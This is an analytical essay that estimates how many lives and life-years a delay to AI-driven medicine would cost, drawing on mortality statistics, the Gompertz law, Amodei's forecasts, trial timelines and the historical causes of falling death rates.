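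Medicine postpones deaths, and a count of forgone lives doesn't show by how long. If AI medicine halved death rates at every age without stopping ageing, annual deaths would eventually climb back to about 91% of their old level. If A is set to that later level, a one-year delay forgoes fewer than 6 million lives. The estimate of 31.5 million is right for the first years after AI medicine comes into use, but over a century the smaller one is.

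Counting life-years avoids this difficulty, because a death that medicine postpones from age 80 to 92 counts as 12 years no matter when the later death happens. In Vaupel's Swedish life tables, a 1% cut in death rates lengthened life by about a tenth of a year, so preventing a randomly chosen death adds ten or eleven years on average. The average is higher in poor countries, where more children and young adults die.

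The years gained fall steeply with age. The table below uses a population that follows the Gompertz law with a life expectancy of about 81. The last column shows the average years lost for each of the 8.2 billion people alive if all 31.5 million forgone deaths happened at one age.

| Age at death | Years left at today's death rates | Years left if AI medicine halves them | Cost of a one-year delay per living person |
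|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51.0 | 58.5 | 82 days |
| 65 | 19.6 | 25.8 | 36 days |
| 80 | 9.9 | 14.5 | 20 days |

The table's figure for a 65-year-old is close to the world average. According to IPS News, which uses UN figures, people aged 65 can now expect to live another 18 years, compared with 11 in 1950. The table probably overstates the years gained by the oldest group, since people who die at 80 tend to be sicker than others of that age and would gain fewer years from surviving one illness.

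A one-year delay would lose far more years of life if AI medicine ended ageing. If the medicine prevented all 63 million deaths and gave each person Bostrom's 1,400 years, the delay would lose 88 billion life-years, or almost 11 years for every person alive. The number of deaths is twice that in the bottom row of the table, but the number of lost years is about 190 times as high. An estimate of the loss from delay therefore needs to include how long the survivors would live, as well as the daily death toll.

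The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will be at 80 or above, compared with 17% in 1995. Without a treatment for ageing, preventing a typical death in the 2050s will therefore save fewer years of life than preventing one today, which offsets part of the rise in the number of deaths. With such a treatment, age at death would hardly matter, because an 80-year-old whose death was prevented would gain about as many years as a 30-year-old.

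### Who dies while the world waits

The UN's figure of 63 million deaths a year is 0.77% of the world's population, less than a third of the constant 2.5% that Bostrom assumes. The UN's share is low because the world's population is young.

In the 2026 estimates in *All countries*, a table from France's national institute for demographic studies (INED), life expectancy is 64.4 years in Africa and 79.6 in Europe. Yet only 7.5 of every 1,000 Africans die each year, compared with 11.4 of every 1,000 Europeans, because 3.8% of Africans are 65 or over, compared with 21.4% of Europeans. Treating Africa's death rate as a constant hazard would imply an average African lifespan of 133 years.

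The next table shows the share of people who die during delays of different lengths. The first column of percentages is total deaths divided by today's population, based on UN figures and assuming that deaths keep rising by 746,000 a year. The total includes some children not yet born, so the percentages slightly overstate the share of people alive today who die.

| Delay | Deaths on the UN's figures | Constant hazard of 2.5% (Bostrom) | Constant hazard of 1% (Jones) |
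|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 5 years | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 years | 8% | 22% | 10% |
| 20 years | 17% | 39% | 18% |
| 30 years | 27% | 53% | 26% |

Bostrom's rate is too high by a factor of about three for a short delay and about two over 30 years. Jones's rate of 1% stays close to the UN's figures for that whole period.

A single death rate also hides how much the risk of dying during a delay varies with age. In the Gompertz population with a life expectancy of 81, about 1% of 30-year-olds, 18% of 65-year-olds and 54% of 80-year-olds die during a ten-year delay. With a constant annual hazard of 2.5%, 22% of each group would die. Bostrom discusses the resulting conflict of interest but doesn't include it in his formulas. He writes that the old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier launch and that healthy young people can wait longer, though a grandparent might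 accept some delay for a grandchild's sake.

### Amodei's compressed century

All these estimates need a value for A, the number of deaths once AI medicine is in full use. The best-known forecast is in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI will compress the progress human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years into five to ten. That period begins when "powerful AI" arrives, which he pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre. These systems would do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and telling people or laboratory robots how to run them.

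He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could raise the rate at least tenfold, for three reasons. The same people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to use it to edit genes. And many discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on them in parallel. He doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

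The forecast is a multiple of conventional progress, so its value depends on the baseline chosen for that progress. Amodei makes the same point when he suggests asking what people could do without AI in the next hundred years. The table below uses three baselines, in which death rates fall at 1% a year or at the low or high rate in Britain's official projections. Each row compares the number of deaths ten years after AI arrives with today's number, ignoring population ageing.

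| Yearly fall in death rates without AI | Life expectancy gained from 50–100 years of such progress | Deaths after ten years without AI | Deaths after ten years with AI | Lives forgone by a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3–6 years | 95% of today's | 61–78% | 11–22 million |
| 1% | 6–11 years | 90% | 37–61% | 19–34 million |
| 1.9% | 11–21 years | 83% | 15–39% | 28–43 million |

Under Amodei's forecast, a delay forgoes more lives if conventional progress is faster. In the earlier example, faster conventional progress instead cut the loss from 31.5 million to 22 million, because AI medicine had a fixed endpoint and every improvement made without AI left it less to do. In Amodei's forecast, AI multiplies whatever people would have achieved without it, so faster conventional progress gives AI larger gains to bring forward. Someone who accepts his multiple but is pessimistic about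 conventional medicine therefore has to be fairly pessimistic about AI medicine too.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes Amodei's argument that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so a second doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". Under the Gompertz conversion, going from 75 to 150 in a century would require death rates at every age to fall by almost 7% a year, more than three times the high rate in the British projections. Amodei concedes that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood and that slowing ageing would take different methods. But he argues that smooth long-run trends are usually made up of very different advances, and points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by as much as half.

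The answer is weak for this trend because a country can nearly eliminate child deaths only once, and lowering death rates among the old is much harder. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Amodei stated the claim as a conditional, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He said that if one believes doubling the human lifespan would take a hundred years, then AI might do it in five to ten. The condition is an extremely optimistic forecast of how fast death rates would fall without advanced AI.

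### How much time trials leave

New treatments have to pass clinical trials before they can lower death rates. In the 2024 essay, Amodei argued that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need large studies to detect such a small benefit. Drugs with big effects need smaller trials, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. He considered about a year per drug realistic, which would allow several rounds of trial and error within a decade.

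Amodei's more recent estimate for the present system is much slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and that without reform AI "will simply jam or overload this system". At that pace, only drugs that enter the pipeline in the first two or three years after powerful AI arrives could reach patients within ten years of its arrival. A second round of drugs that built on the results of the first would finish after 14 to 16 years. The five-to-ten-year forecast therefore depends on regulators changing how they work, as well as on what AI can discover.

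His proposed reforms include accepting computer predictions of a drug's toxicity in place of some animal tests, and comparing patients with a simulated control group so that trials need fewer volunteers. He also wants regulators to accept surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements such as a blood marker that are used in place of a later outcome such as survival. These endpoints matter most for ageing, where waiting to see whether people live longer takes decades. Amodei admits in the earlier essay that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years and not know it yet.

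It is also uncertain how long approved treatments would take to reach patients. Amodei thinks medicine has an unusually good record of getting new products to patients, whereas Bostrom expects worldwide use to take considerably longer than approval. An eight-year trial followed by eight years of distribution would take 16 years, during which conventional progress of 1% a year would cut death rates by about 15%. The lower estimate of 22 million lives per year of delay therefore fits a world where regulation doesn't change and AI medicine has a fixed endpoint.

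Limited trial capacity could further reduce the number of lives lost to a delay. If regulators and hospitals can test only a certain number of drugs a year, and promising candidates are already waiting, an AI that arrives a year earlier mostly lengthens the queue. Its benefit would then come from proposing better candidates. Companies already have AI-assisted drugs in trials, and these will compete for the same places whether or not advanced AI arrives on time.

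A faster roll-out can save more lives than a short delay forgoes. When a benefit spreads evenly over L years, the deaths that happen because treatments have not yet reached everyone equal half of L times the number of deaths the treatments would eventually prevent each year. If AI medicine would eventually prevent 31.5 million deaths a year, shortening the roll-out from 20 years to 15 would save about 79 million lives, while a two-year delay would forgo 63 million. A two-year delay with trial reform that shortened the roll-out this much would therefore lose fewer lives than an on-time launch into the present system. This is not an argument for delay, because governments could make the same reforms without one.

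## How fast death rates have fallen, and what lowered them

Britain's official projections assume that death rates will fall by 0.5% to 1.9% a year. An analyst needs to know how fast death rates have fallen before, and why, to judge that range or any other mortality baseline. The causes matter because some, such as clean water and less smoking, depend little on new drugs and could keep lowering death rates even if drug research slowed.

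### The record since 1840

The longest-running summary of the decline uses best-practice life expectancy, the highest national life expectancy in the world in a given year. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) used national life tables going back to 1840 to fit a straight line to the record for women. The record rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan around 2000. The line rises by 0.243 years per calendar year, usually rounded to 2.5 years per decade, and accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the record. The men's record rose almost as steadily but more slowly, by 0.222 years per year, so the gap between the sexes grew from two years to six.

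Oeppen and Vaupel disputed experts' claims that life expectancy was close to a ceiling. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that it could not exceed 64.75 years without radical innovations. He had no data for New Zealand, where the life expectancy of non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 in 1921. Real populations also exceeded the ceilings that later experts proposed, on average five years after publication. Oeppen and Vaupel concluded from this history that the central forecast should continue the line, which would take the record to 100 years by about 2060.

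The line is less useful as a baseline for any particular country. Only nine countries had held the women's record by the time of the study, and New Zealand's long run at the top is based on figures that exclude the Maori. In the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *The Linear Rise in Life Expectancy* (2006), a volume of responses to the 2002 paper, Ronald Lee and Juha Alho argue that countries cannot keep up with the record for long, because their gains tend to slow once they have caught up. The record's steadiness is also disputed. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a critical reassessment of the data, concludes that progress was faster while countries were defeating infectious diseases than during the later fall in heart disease. Japanese women still held the record in 2025, but their life expectancy was 87.33 years, compared with about 91 on the line.

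### Where life expectancy stands now

Average life expectancy worldwide has risen faster than the record. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026), which uses United Nations data, gives a life expectancy of 46.39 years in 1950 and about 73.78 in 2026, a gain of 3.6 years per decade. It fell by around 3.8 years between 1958 and 1960, when China had a famine, and fell again during the COVID-19 pandemic.

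According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), the pandemic caused 22.1 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. That is close to 22 million, the lower estimate of the deaths that would go unprevented if AI medicine were delayed by a year. In 2021, the worst year, deaths were 17.9% above the expected level. Under the Gompertz rule, an increase of that size at every age should shorten life expectancy by about 1.8 years, and Macrotrends' *World Life Expectancy (1950-2025)* shows life expectancy rebounding by almost exactly that much between 2021 and 2022.

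Estimates differ on whether life expectancy has fully recovered from the pandemic. Longevity Alliance's *Global life expectancy is rising once again* quotes the UN's finding that nearly all countries have returned to their pre-pandemic levels since 2022. WHO puts overall life expectancy in 2023 slightly below its 2019 level, although women's had fully recovered.

US life expectancy peaked at just under 79 years in 2014, stayed roughly flat for several years, and fell to just under 76.5 in 2021, according to The Independent's *US life expectancy hit an all-time high in 2024, CDC says*. It reached 78.4 in 2023 and a record 79 in 2024, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). Despite strong gains in 2023 and 2024, life expectancy was therefore almost the same in 2024 as in 2014.

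Life expectancy in Japan, the leading country, has not fully recovered from declines in 2021 and 2022. It was 87.71 years for women and 81.56 for men in 2020, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (聯合新聞網), and 87.33 and 81.35 in 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025*. Japan's men now rank seventh, behind first-placed Sweden at 82.52 years, according to the Japanese health ministry's ranking in San Marino RTV's *Le donne più longeve al mondo*.

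### From years of life to falls in death rates

Models of AI risk depend on how fast death rates fall, which cannot be calculated directly from gains in life expectancy. Saving a newborn adds most of a lifetime to the total years lived, while saving an 80-year-old adds perhaps ten years. Before 1950, most of the gain in record life expectancy came from lower death rates among the young, so it could rise by 2.5 years a decade while death rates among the old hardly changed.

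In Switzerland, gains in life expectancy from one birth year to the next have come increasingly from lower death rates in old age. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) estimates that, for people born between 1900 and 1938, lower death rates under age five accounted for 46% of the gain and lower death rates over age 60 for 21%. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the shares are 35% and 45%, although these figures rely partly on forecasts. Most people whom a delay to AI would put at risk are old, so the relevant history is of death rates in later life.

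Remaining life expectancy can be used to estimate how fast death rates fell in Japan. Oeppen and Vaupel report that a 65-year-old Japanese woman could expect 13 more years in 1950 and 22 more around 2000. If death rates follow a Gompertz curve with a slope of 0.09, these figures imply death rates at 65 of about 2.9% a year in 1950 and 0.9% around 2000, a fall of about 2.3% a year. Over the same half century, the chance of a 65-year-old woman reaching 100 rose from less than one in 1,000 to one in 20.

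Japan was exceptional, so Western Europe is a better guide to what an ordinary rich country achieves. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) assembled death and population counts for 450 regions in 13 countries, home to about 400 million people. They smoothed out random variation in small regions and calculated the chance of dying within three age ranges. The table shows the average yearly fall in those chances, along with the Japanese estimate.

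| Population and period | Ages | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1950 to about 2000 | 65 and over | 2.3% | – |
| Western Europe, 1992–2019 | 35–54 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Western Europe, 1992–2019 | 55–74 | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Western Europe, 1992–2019 | 75–84 | 1.6% | 1.4% |

The European figures slightly understate the fall in yearly death rates because they measure the chance of dying over ten or twenty years. In a population with a life expectancy of about 81, roughly four in ten 75-year-olds die before 85. To cut that proportion by 1.5%, yearly death rates must fall by about 1.9%. Life expectancy offers a second check. In the average region, it rose by 60 days a year for women and 89 for men, which by the Gompertz rule corresponds to annual falls in death rates of 1.5% and 2.2%.

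A baseline that continued Western Europe's record from 1992 to 2019 would therefore have death rates falling by 1.5% to 2% a year. That is close to the 1.9% in Britain's optimistic projection and well above the 1.1% in its main one. The British statisticians are in effect assuming slower progress than in most of the past generation. The Western European averages already include some of the recent slowdown, which was sharpest between ages 55 and 74. The data also stop at age 84, while the Gompertz rule needs death rates up to about 95. Oeppen and Vaupel cite evidence that death rates have fallen even among centenarians, but the evidence that mortality curves converge near 95 suggests a slower decline at those ages.

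The US death rate, adjusted for the changing age of the population, was only about 4% lower in 2025 than in 2019, an average fall of 0.7% a year, according to McPhillips (2026), in *US life expectancy on track to reach record high*. In 2025 alone it fell 4.6%, to 689.2 per 100,000, according to Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*. That one-year fall is more than twice the pace of Western Europe, but it would be a misleading baseline because most of the recent improvement was a return to pre-pandemic rates.

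The falls in 2025 also varied widely by age. The death rate fell by 11% among people aged 25 to 34, helped by a steep decline in drug overdoses, but by less than 2% in each ten-year group between 45 and 74. It fell by 7.6% among people aged 85 and over, but part of that fall is probably due to a change in how the population was estimated. Ahmad and colleagues note that the method changed between the two years, and dividing the number of deaths by the death rate implies that the number of Americans in this age group grew by 9% in a single year, more than ageing can plausibly explain.

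### What lowered death rates

Two waves account for most of the decline. In the first, from the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, countries brought infectious diseases under control. Cities filtered and chlorinated their water and built sewers, families ate better and lived in less crowded homes, and governments vaccinated children against diseases such as diphtheria. Antibiotics came late in this wave, and doctors could not prescribe penicillin widely until the 1940s. Children and young adults gained most because infections had killed so many of them.

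The second wave began around 1970 in many rich countries and mainly benefited people past middle age. Deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell as fewer people smoked, doctors treated high blood pressure, and hospitals became better at keeping heart patients alive. Demographers call this the cardiovascular revolution, and few of them foresaw it. Bonnet and colleagues recall that many people in the 1960s believed mortality could hardly fall further, since rich countries had nearly eliminated the main infectious diseases.

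That mistake is a reason to base forecasts on the long-run trend. An analyst in 1965 who counted only the gains expected from known treatments would have predicted stagnation and missed decades of progress. But each wave of progress eventually runs out, and nobody can know when another will start or how large it will be. Bonnet and colleagues mention better prevention and treatment of cancer and dementia as possible sources of a third wave.

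Behaviour can raise or lower death rates decades later. Bonnet and colleagues attribute rising mortality among women in western Germany partly to their taking up smoking later than women elsewhere. Over the next twenty years, smoking from decades ago will probably cause some deaths, and some of the fall in death rates will probably come from other people having quit, regardless of what research is done now.

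### Dividing the credit

Historians and economists have long disagreed about how much of the decline in death rates was due to medicine. The physician Thomas McKeown argued that rising living standards caused most of the decline in the early decades, and that targeted public-health and medical measures mattered little. Later research has overturned much of his case, but his question remains, and three American studies have tried to estimate the answer for different periods.

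David Cutler and Grant Miller studied the first wave in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), using death rates in 13 large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Because the cities began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years, Cutler and Miller could estimate the effect of clean water by comparing changes in death rates in cities that had just started treatment with changes in cities that had not yet done so. They attributed to clean water nearly half of the total fall in mortality, three quarters of the fall in infant mortality and almost two thirds of the fall in child mortality. It cost about $500 per year of life saved, in 2003 dollars.

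The method works only if the timing of the new waterworks had nothing to do with other improvements. A city that cleaned its water might also have inspected its milk and built better sewers in the same years, and the calculation would then credit water with the effects of all three. In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022), Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees used data from 25 cities up to 1940 and found that neither clean water nor the other measures they tested, including sewage treatment and rules on milk, contributed substantially to the decline in total or infant mortality. Clean water's share of nearly a half now looks like an upper estimate.

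In the second study, *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000* (2007), Earl Ford and colleagues calculated how many people would have died of coronary disease in 2000 if the death rates of 1980 had continued. The actual number was 341,745 lower. They then multiplied the number of patients who received each treatment by the benefit measured in clinical trials, and did a similar calculation for changes in smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors. Treatments accounted for about 47% of the reduction and changes in risk factors for about 44%, leaving about 9% unexplained.

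Among the risk factors, lower cholesterol contributed 24% of the total reduction, lower blood pressure 20%, less smoking 12% and more exercise 5%. Rising body weight and diabetes offset 18 percentage points of this. Coronary death rates for both men and women fell by about 3.5% a year over the two decades, roughly twice the pace of the general decline in Western Europe since 1992. The weakest step in the estimate is the assumption that ordinary patients benefit as much as trial volunteers, who tend to be younger, healthier and more likely to take their pills. The split between treatments and risk factors is also partly a matter of classification, since people can lower their blood pressure with drugs or a better diet, and the model has to estimate how much each contributed.

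In *Contributions of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, and Other Medical Care to US Life Expectancy Changes, 1990–2015* (2020), Jason Buxbaum, Cutler and others studied why American life expectancy rose by 3.3 years in that period. They calculated how much each cause of death contributed and picked out the 12 conditions that mattered most, which together explain 85% of the gain. For each condition, they used published studies to divide the change between public health, drugs, other medical care and everything else. The last two columns of the table convert these shares into years of life and, with the Gompertz rule, into the yearly fall in death rates that would produce those years.

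| Source of the change | Share of the gain | Years of life | Yearly fall in death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health, including less smoking | 44% | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Drugs | 35% | 1.2 | 0.4% |
| Other medical care | 13% | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| Other or unknown, including overdoses | −7% | −0.2 | −0.1% |
| Conditions outside the 12 | 15% | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Total | 100% | 3.3 | 1.2% |

The shares are only as reliable as the studies behind them, which differ in method and are limited for some of the conditions. The division also treats each source as if it worked alone. A smoker who quits and takes a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, may survive because of both, and any rule for splitting the credit between them is somewhat arbitrary.

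Even with a wide margin of error, these results limit how much the baseline fall in death rates would slow if drug research falters. American death rates would still have fallen by about 0.8% a year between 1990 and 2015 if drugs had contributed nothing, and by about 1% if drugs had contributed half as much as they did. The growing cost of finding each new drug therefore puts perhaps a third of conventional progress at risk. Any slowdown would also take time to appear, because better use of existing drugs can go on lowering death rates for decades after their discovery. Many of the drugs that saved lives in those years were already in use before 1990. Doctors had prescribed beta blockers, which slow the heart, since the 1960s, and the first statin reached American pharmacies in 1987.

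### Catching up

Most people who die each year live in countries that have not yet made full use of existing treatments and public-health measures. Life expectancy in Africa is almost 16 years lower than in Northern America, according to UN figures published by INED. If poorer countries adopted what richer ones already do, world death rates would fall without any new discoveries. This process was quick within Europe. Bonnet and colleagues found that in the 1990s, male life expectancy rose by 129 days a year in the regions where it was lowest and by 90 days a year in those where it was highest. Eastern Germany made some of the biggest gains after the Berlin Wall fell, as better living standards, wider access to care and healthier habits brought a fall in cardiovascular deaths that the region had largely missed.

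*Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk et al., 2018) gives the most direct estimate of how much the world could gain this way. It covers 61 conditions that good health care or public health can largely prevent from killing people, and compares deaths from them in 137 low- and middle-income countries with the outcomes in 23 rich countries with strong health systems. The poorer countries had 15.6 million excess deaths in 2016. Public-health measures could have prevented about 7 million of them, and health care the other 8.6 million. Of those 8.6 million people, 5 million had received poor-quality care and 3.6 million had not used any.

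About 55 million people died worldwide that year. Deaths that better health care could have prevented made up roughly 15% of the total, and all the excess deaths together made up 28%. If poorer countries closed the gap in health care steadily over thirty years, world death rates would fall by about 0.6% a year. If they eliminated all the excess deaths over the same period, death rates would fall by 1.1% a year.

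The historical record is a rough check on that pace. In 1950 the women's record was about 73 years and the world average for both sexes was about 46, a gap of about 27 years. The gap is now between 13 and 14 years, so it has halved in about 75 years while the women's record kept rising. If it halved again over the next 75 years, catch-up would add about 0.9 years of life expectancy per decade, equivalent to death rates falling by about 0.8% a year. This is within the range from Kruk and colleagues' figures, although the Gompertz rule is less reliable for countries where many children still die. Child mortality has fallen much faster, from about 94 deaths before age five per 1,000 births worldwide in 1990 to 37 in 2023, or by 2.8% a year.

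Both estimates could be too high. Poorer countries may not reach the benchmark set by the 23 rich countries in thirty years, or at all. Wars, epidemics and cuts in health budgets can reverse progress, and WHO reports that none of the numerical global health targets for 2030 is on track. The number of avoidable deaths is also partly a model estimate, because WHO has meaningful information on the cause of death for only about 12 million of the 61 million people who died in 2023, and researchers have to infer the rest.

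Closing the gap in health care would by itself cut world deaths by 15%, the reduction assumed in the lower estimate of 22 million lives forgone per year of delay. If 3.6 million people a year die without using health care that already exists, a better drug will not save most of them until they have a clinic they can reach and afford. Government spending to build and staff those clinics would both lower baseline death rates and speed up the roll-out of AI medicine. AI that helps nurses diagnose and treat patients might help some of the 5 million who die each year after poor care, but today's systems can already do part of that work, and any lives they save count as conventional progress.

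## Why gains in life expectancy are slowing, and how far forecasts disagree

Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries is rising more slowly than it did for most of the twentieth century. Part of the slowdown occurs because, when few people die young, the same percentage cut in death rates adds fewer years to the average life. The rest occurs because death rates are falling more slowly than before, mostly among people in late middle age. Models of AI risk use death rates, so only the slower fall in death rates should reduce the rate of improvement they assume without advanced AI.

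### The same progress adds fewer years

A 1% cut in death rates prevents about one death in a hundred, and the gain depends on how long those people would otherwise have lived. Demographers write the average number of years lost per death as e† (e-dagger). Dividing it by life expectancy at birth, e0, gives life-table entropy:

H = e† / e0

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz proposed the measure in 1977, according to *The threshold age of Keyfitz' entropy* (2019). It gives the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates at all ages fall by 1%. An equivalent formula uses ℓ(x), the share of newborns who survive to age x:

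H = −∫ ℓ(x) · ln ℓ(x) dx / ∫ ℓ(x) dx

Su and Canudas-Romo (2024), in *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)*, explain that entropy is 0 if everybody dies at the same age and 1 if death rates are equal at all ages. Jones and Bostrom assume the second case, known as constant hazard. Under that assumption, an 80-year-old can expect to live as many more years as a newborn, so a death at any age takes away a newborn's full life expectancy, and a 1% cut in death rates raises life expectancy by 1%.

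Real populations are nowhere near that. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2003), in *Decomposing Change in Life Expectancy*, calculated the loss per death in Sweden at three dates. The entropy column below shows their figures divided by life expectancy.

| Sweden | Life expectancy | Years lost per death | Entropy | Yearly fall in death rates | Yearly gain in life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 53.4 | 22.4 | 0.42 | 1.9% | 0.46 years |
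| 1953 | 71.9 | 12.0 | 0.17 | 2.1% | 0.29 years |
| 1998 | 79.3 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 1.6% | 0.19 years |

In 1903 a 1% cut in death rates added 0.22 years to Swedish life expectancy, but by 1998 it added only 0.10 years. If people had faced the same death rate at every age, the 1998 gain would have been 0.79 years, almost eight times as much.

Swedish death rates fell faster around 1953 than around 1903, but life expectancy rose by about a third less each year. In Vaupel and Canudas Romo's formula, the yearly gain in life expectancy is the average fall in death rates multiplied by the years of life lost per death, plus a correction that is positive when death rates fall faster at younger ages. The correction was 0.03 to 0.04 years in 1903, 1953 and 1998. If death rates had fallen as fast in 1998 as in 1903, the gain would have been 0.22 years instead of 0.19. So about nine tenths of the drop in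 the yearly gain between 1903 and 1998 came from the decline in years lost per death, and a tenth from the slower fall in death rates.

Most of this effect is now over in rich countries. In a population that follows the Gompertz law, the average number of years lost per death is close to 1/b, where b is the exponential rate at which mortality rises with age. Vaupel and Canudas Romo put 1/b for Sweden at 13.8 years in 1900, 10.5 in 1950 and 10.1 in 2000. Once child deaths are rare, each 1% cut in death rates adds about a tenth of a year to life expectancy, and this stays roughly constant unless death rates start to climb more steeply with age. The effect therefore explains why life expectancy rose more slowly in 1998 than in 1903, but it explains little of the slowdown between the 1990s and the 2010s.

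Entropy can also fall because death rates rise among older people, since lower death rates reduce entropy below a threshold age but increase it above that age. Okada and Nishiura (2026), in *Changes in life expectancy and life span equality during the COVID-19 epidemic*, found that lifespans in Japan became more equal in 2021 and 2022 while life expectancy fell, probably because the extra deaths were mostly among the elderly. Death rates themselves are therefore a better measure of how fast medicine is progressing.

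### Curing one disease at a time

Eliminating a major disease would raise life expectancy less than it might seem, because most of the people saved would be old and at risk from something else. Vaupel and Canudas Romo published the numbers needed for a rough estimate of the gain in Japan around 1985, when life expectancy was about 77. For each cause of death, they give its share of deaths and the average number of years lost per death. Multiplying the two gives the minimum gain from eliminating that cause.

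| Cause of death, Japan 1985 | Share of deaths | Years lost per death | Minimum gain from eliminating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 20.0% | 13.3 | 2.7 years |
| Heart disease | 22.5% | 8.3 | 1.9 years |
| Stroke and related diseases | 20.2% | 8.6 | 1.7 years |
| Violent deaths | 4.5% | 23.4 | 1.1 years |

Heart disease killed more people than cancer, but its victims were older, so a cure would have added less to life expectancy. Violence killed a fifth as many people as heart disease but took away more than half as many years of life. Curing cancer would have added 2.7 years, roughly as much as 25 years of death rates falling steadily by 1% a year.

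These are minimum gains because the calculation allows a rescued patient to die of the same disease later, which a real cure would prevent. But it also assumes that rescued patients are as healthy as others their age, which overstates the gain.

Curing several diseases together adds more years than the separate gains suggest, because a patient saved from a heart attack could no longer die of cancer instead. The minimum gains from curing cancer, heart disease and stroke separately add up to 6.3 years. Together the three caused 63% of deaths, and if they made up that share at every age, eliminating them all would move the Gompertz curve by about 11 years. Life expectancy therefore rises slowly in a baseline where researchers defeat one disease every few decades, while an AI that cured most major diseases within a decade, as Amodei expects, might add about ten years of life even if it did nothing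 about ageing.

In Japan in the 1980s, death rates from stroke fell by about 7% a year, and stroke's share of deaths fell from 24% to 16% in a decade. The fall in stroke deaths contributed 0.13 of the 0.29 years that life expectancy gained annually. The same effort achieves less later, because a cause of death that has shrunk by a third offers a third less to gain.

### The case that rapid gains are over

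The best-known recent argument for a slowdown is *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century*, by the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues (*Nature Aging*, 2024). According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries (Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain) and in Hong Kong and the United States. Gains slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, where most of the increase in life expectancy has come in the past 25 years. Live Science's *Life expectancy is increasing at a slower rate this century* reports that the slowdown was strongest after 2010.

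Olshansky argues that gains are slowing because medicine has already prevented most early deaths, which leaves ageing itself as the main obstacle to longer life. *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, from his university, the University of Illinois Chicago, reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of six and a half years after 1990. Over 29 years that is 2.2 years per decade, which under the Gompertz rule means death rates fell by about 2% a year. This is high for a period that the study uses to show a slowdown, but the average doesn't show when the gains occurred, and South Korea and Hong Kong raise it.

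The study tested only the forecast of radical life extension, which it defined as a gain in life expectancy of about three years per decade. Under the Gompertz rule, that would require death rates to fall by about 2.7% a year, faster than the long-run record for the leading country. The study found that no long-lived country has sustained this pace. This rules out the most optimistic baselines but leaves open any rate of decline between zero and 2% a year.

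Olshansky and his colleagues also estimated what share of people will live to 100. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on a longevity advocacy site, gives an average of 5.1% of women and 1.8% of men in the populations they studied. The figures were highest in Hong Kong, at 12.8% and 4.4%, and were 3.1% and 1.3% in the United States. The New York Sun's *Humanity Is Hitting Upper Limit of Life Expectancy, New Study Finds* (2024) reports Olshansky's estimate that fewer than 15% of women and 5% of men will reach 100 in most countries, unless treatments can slow ageing.

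For those limits to hold until 2100, death rates could fall by no more than about 0.6% a year for women and 0.4% for men, if the 5.1% and 1.8% reflect the death rates of 2019. The chance of reaching 100 depends on the sum of a person's death rates up to that age, so if every death rate falls to a fraction k of its old level, a chance of p becomes p^k. Women's death rates would therefore have to fall by 36% before 15% of them reached 100, and men's by 25% before 5% did. At the 1.1% annual fall in Britain's main official projection, women would reach their limit around 2060 and men around 2046.

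Olshansky's forecast is therefore about as pessimistic as Britain's low variant of 0.5%. It depends mainly on death rates among the very old. In a Gompertz population, ages over 85 contribute about three quarters of the sum of death rates from birth to 100, so medicine could save many more people in their sixties and seventies without exceeding his limits.

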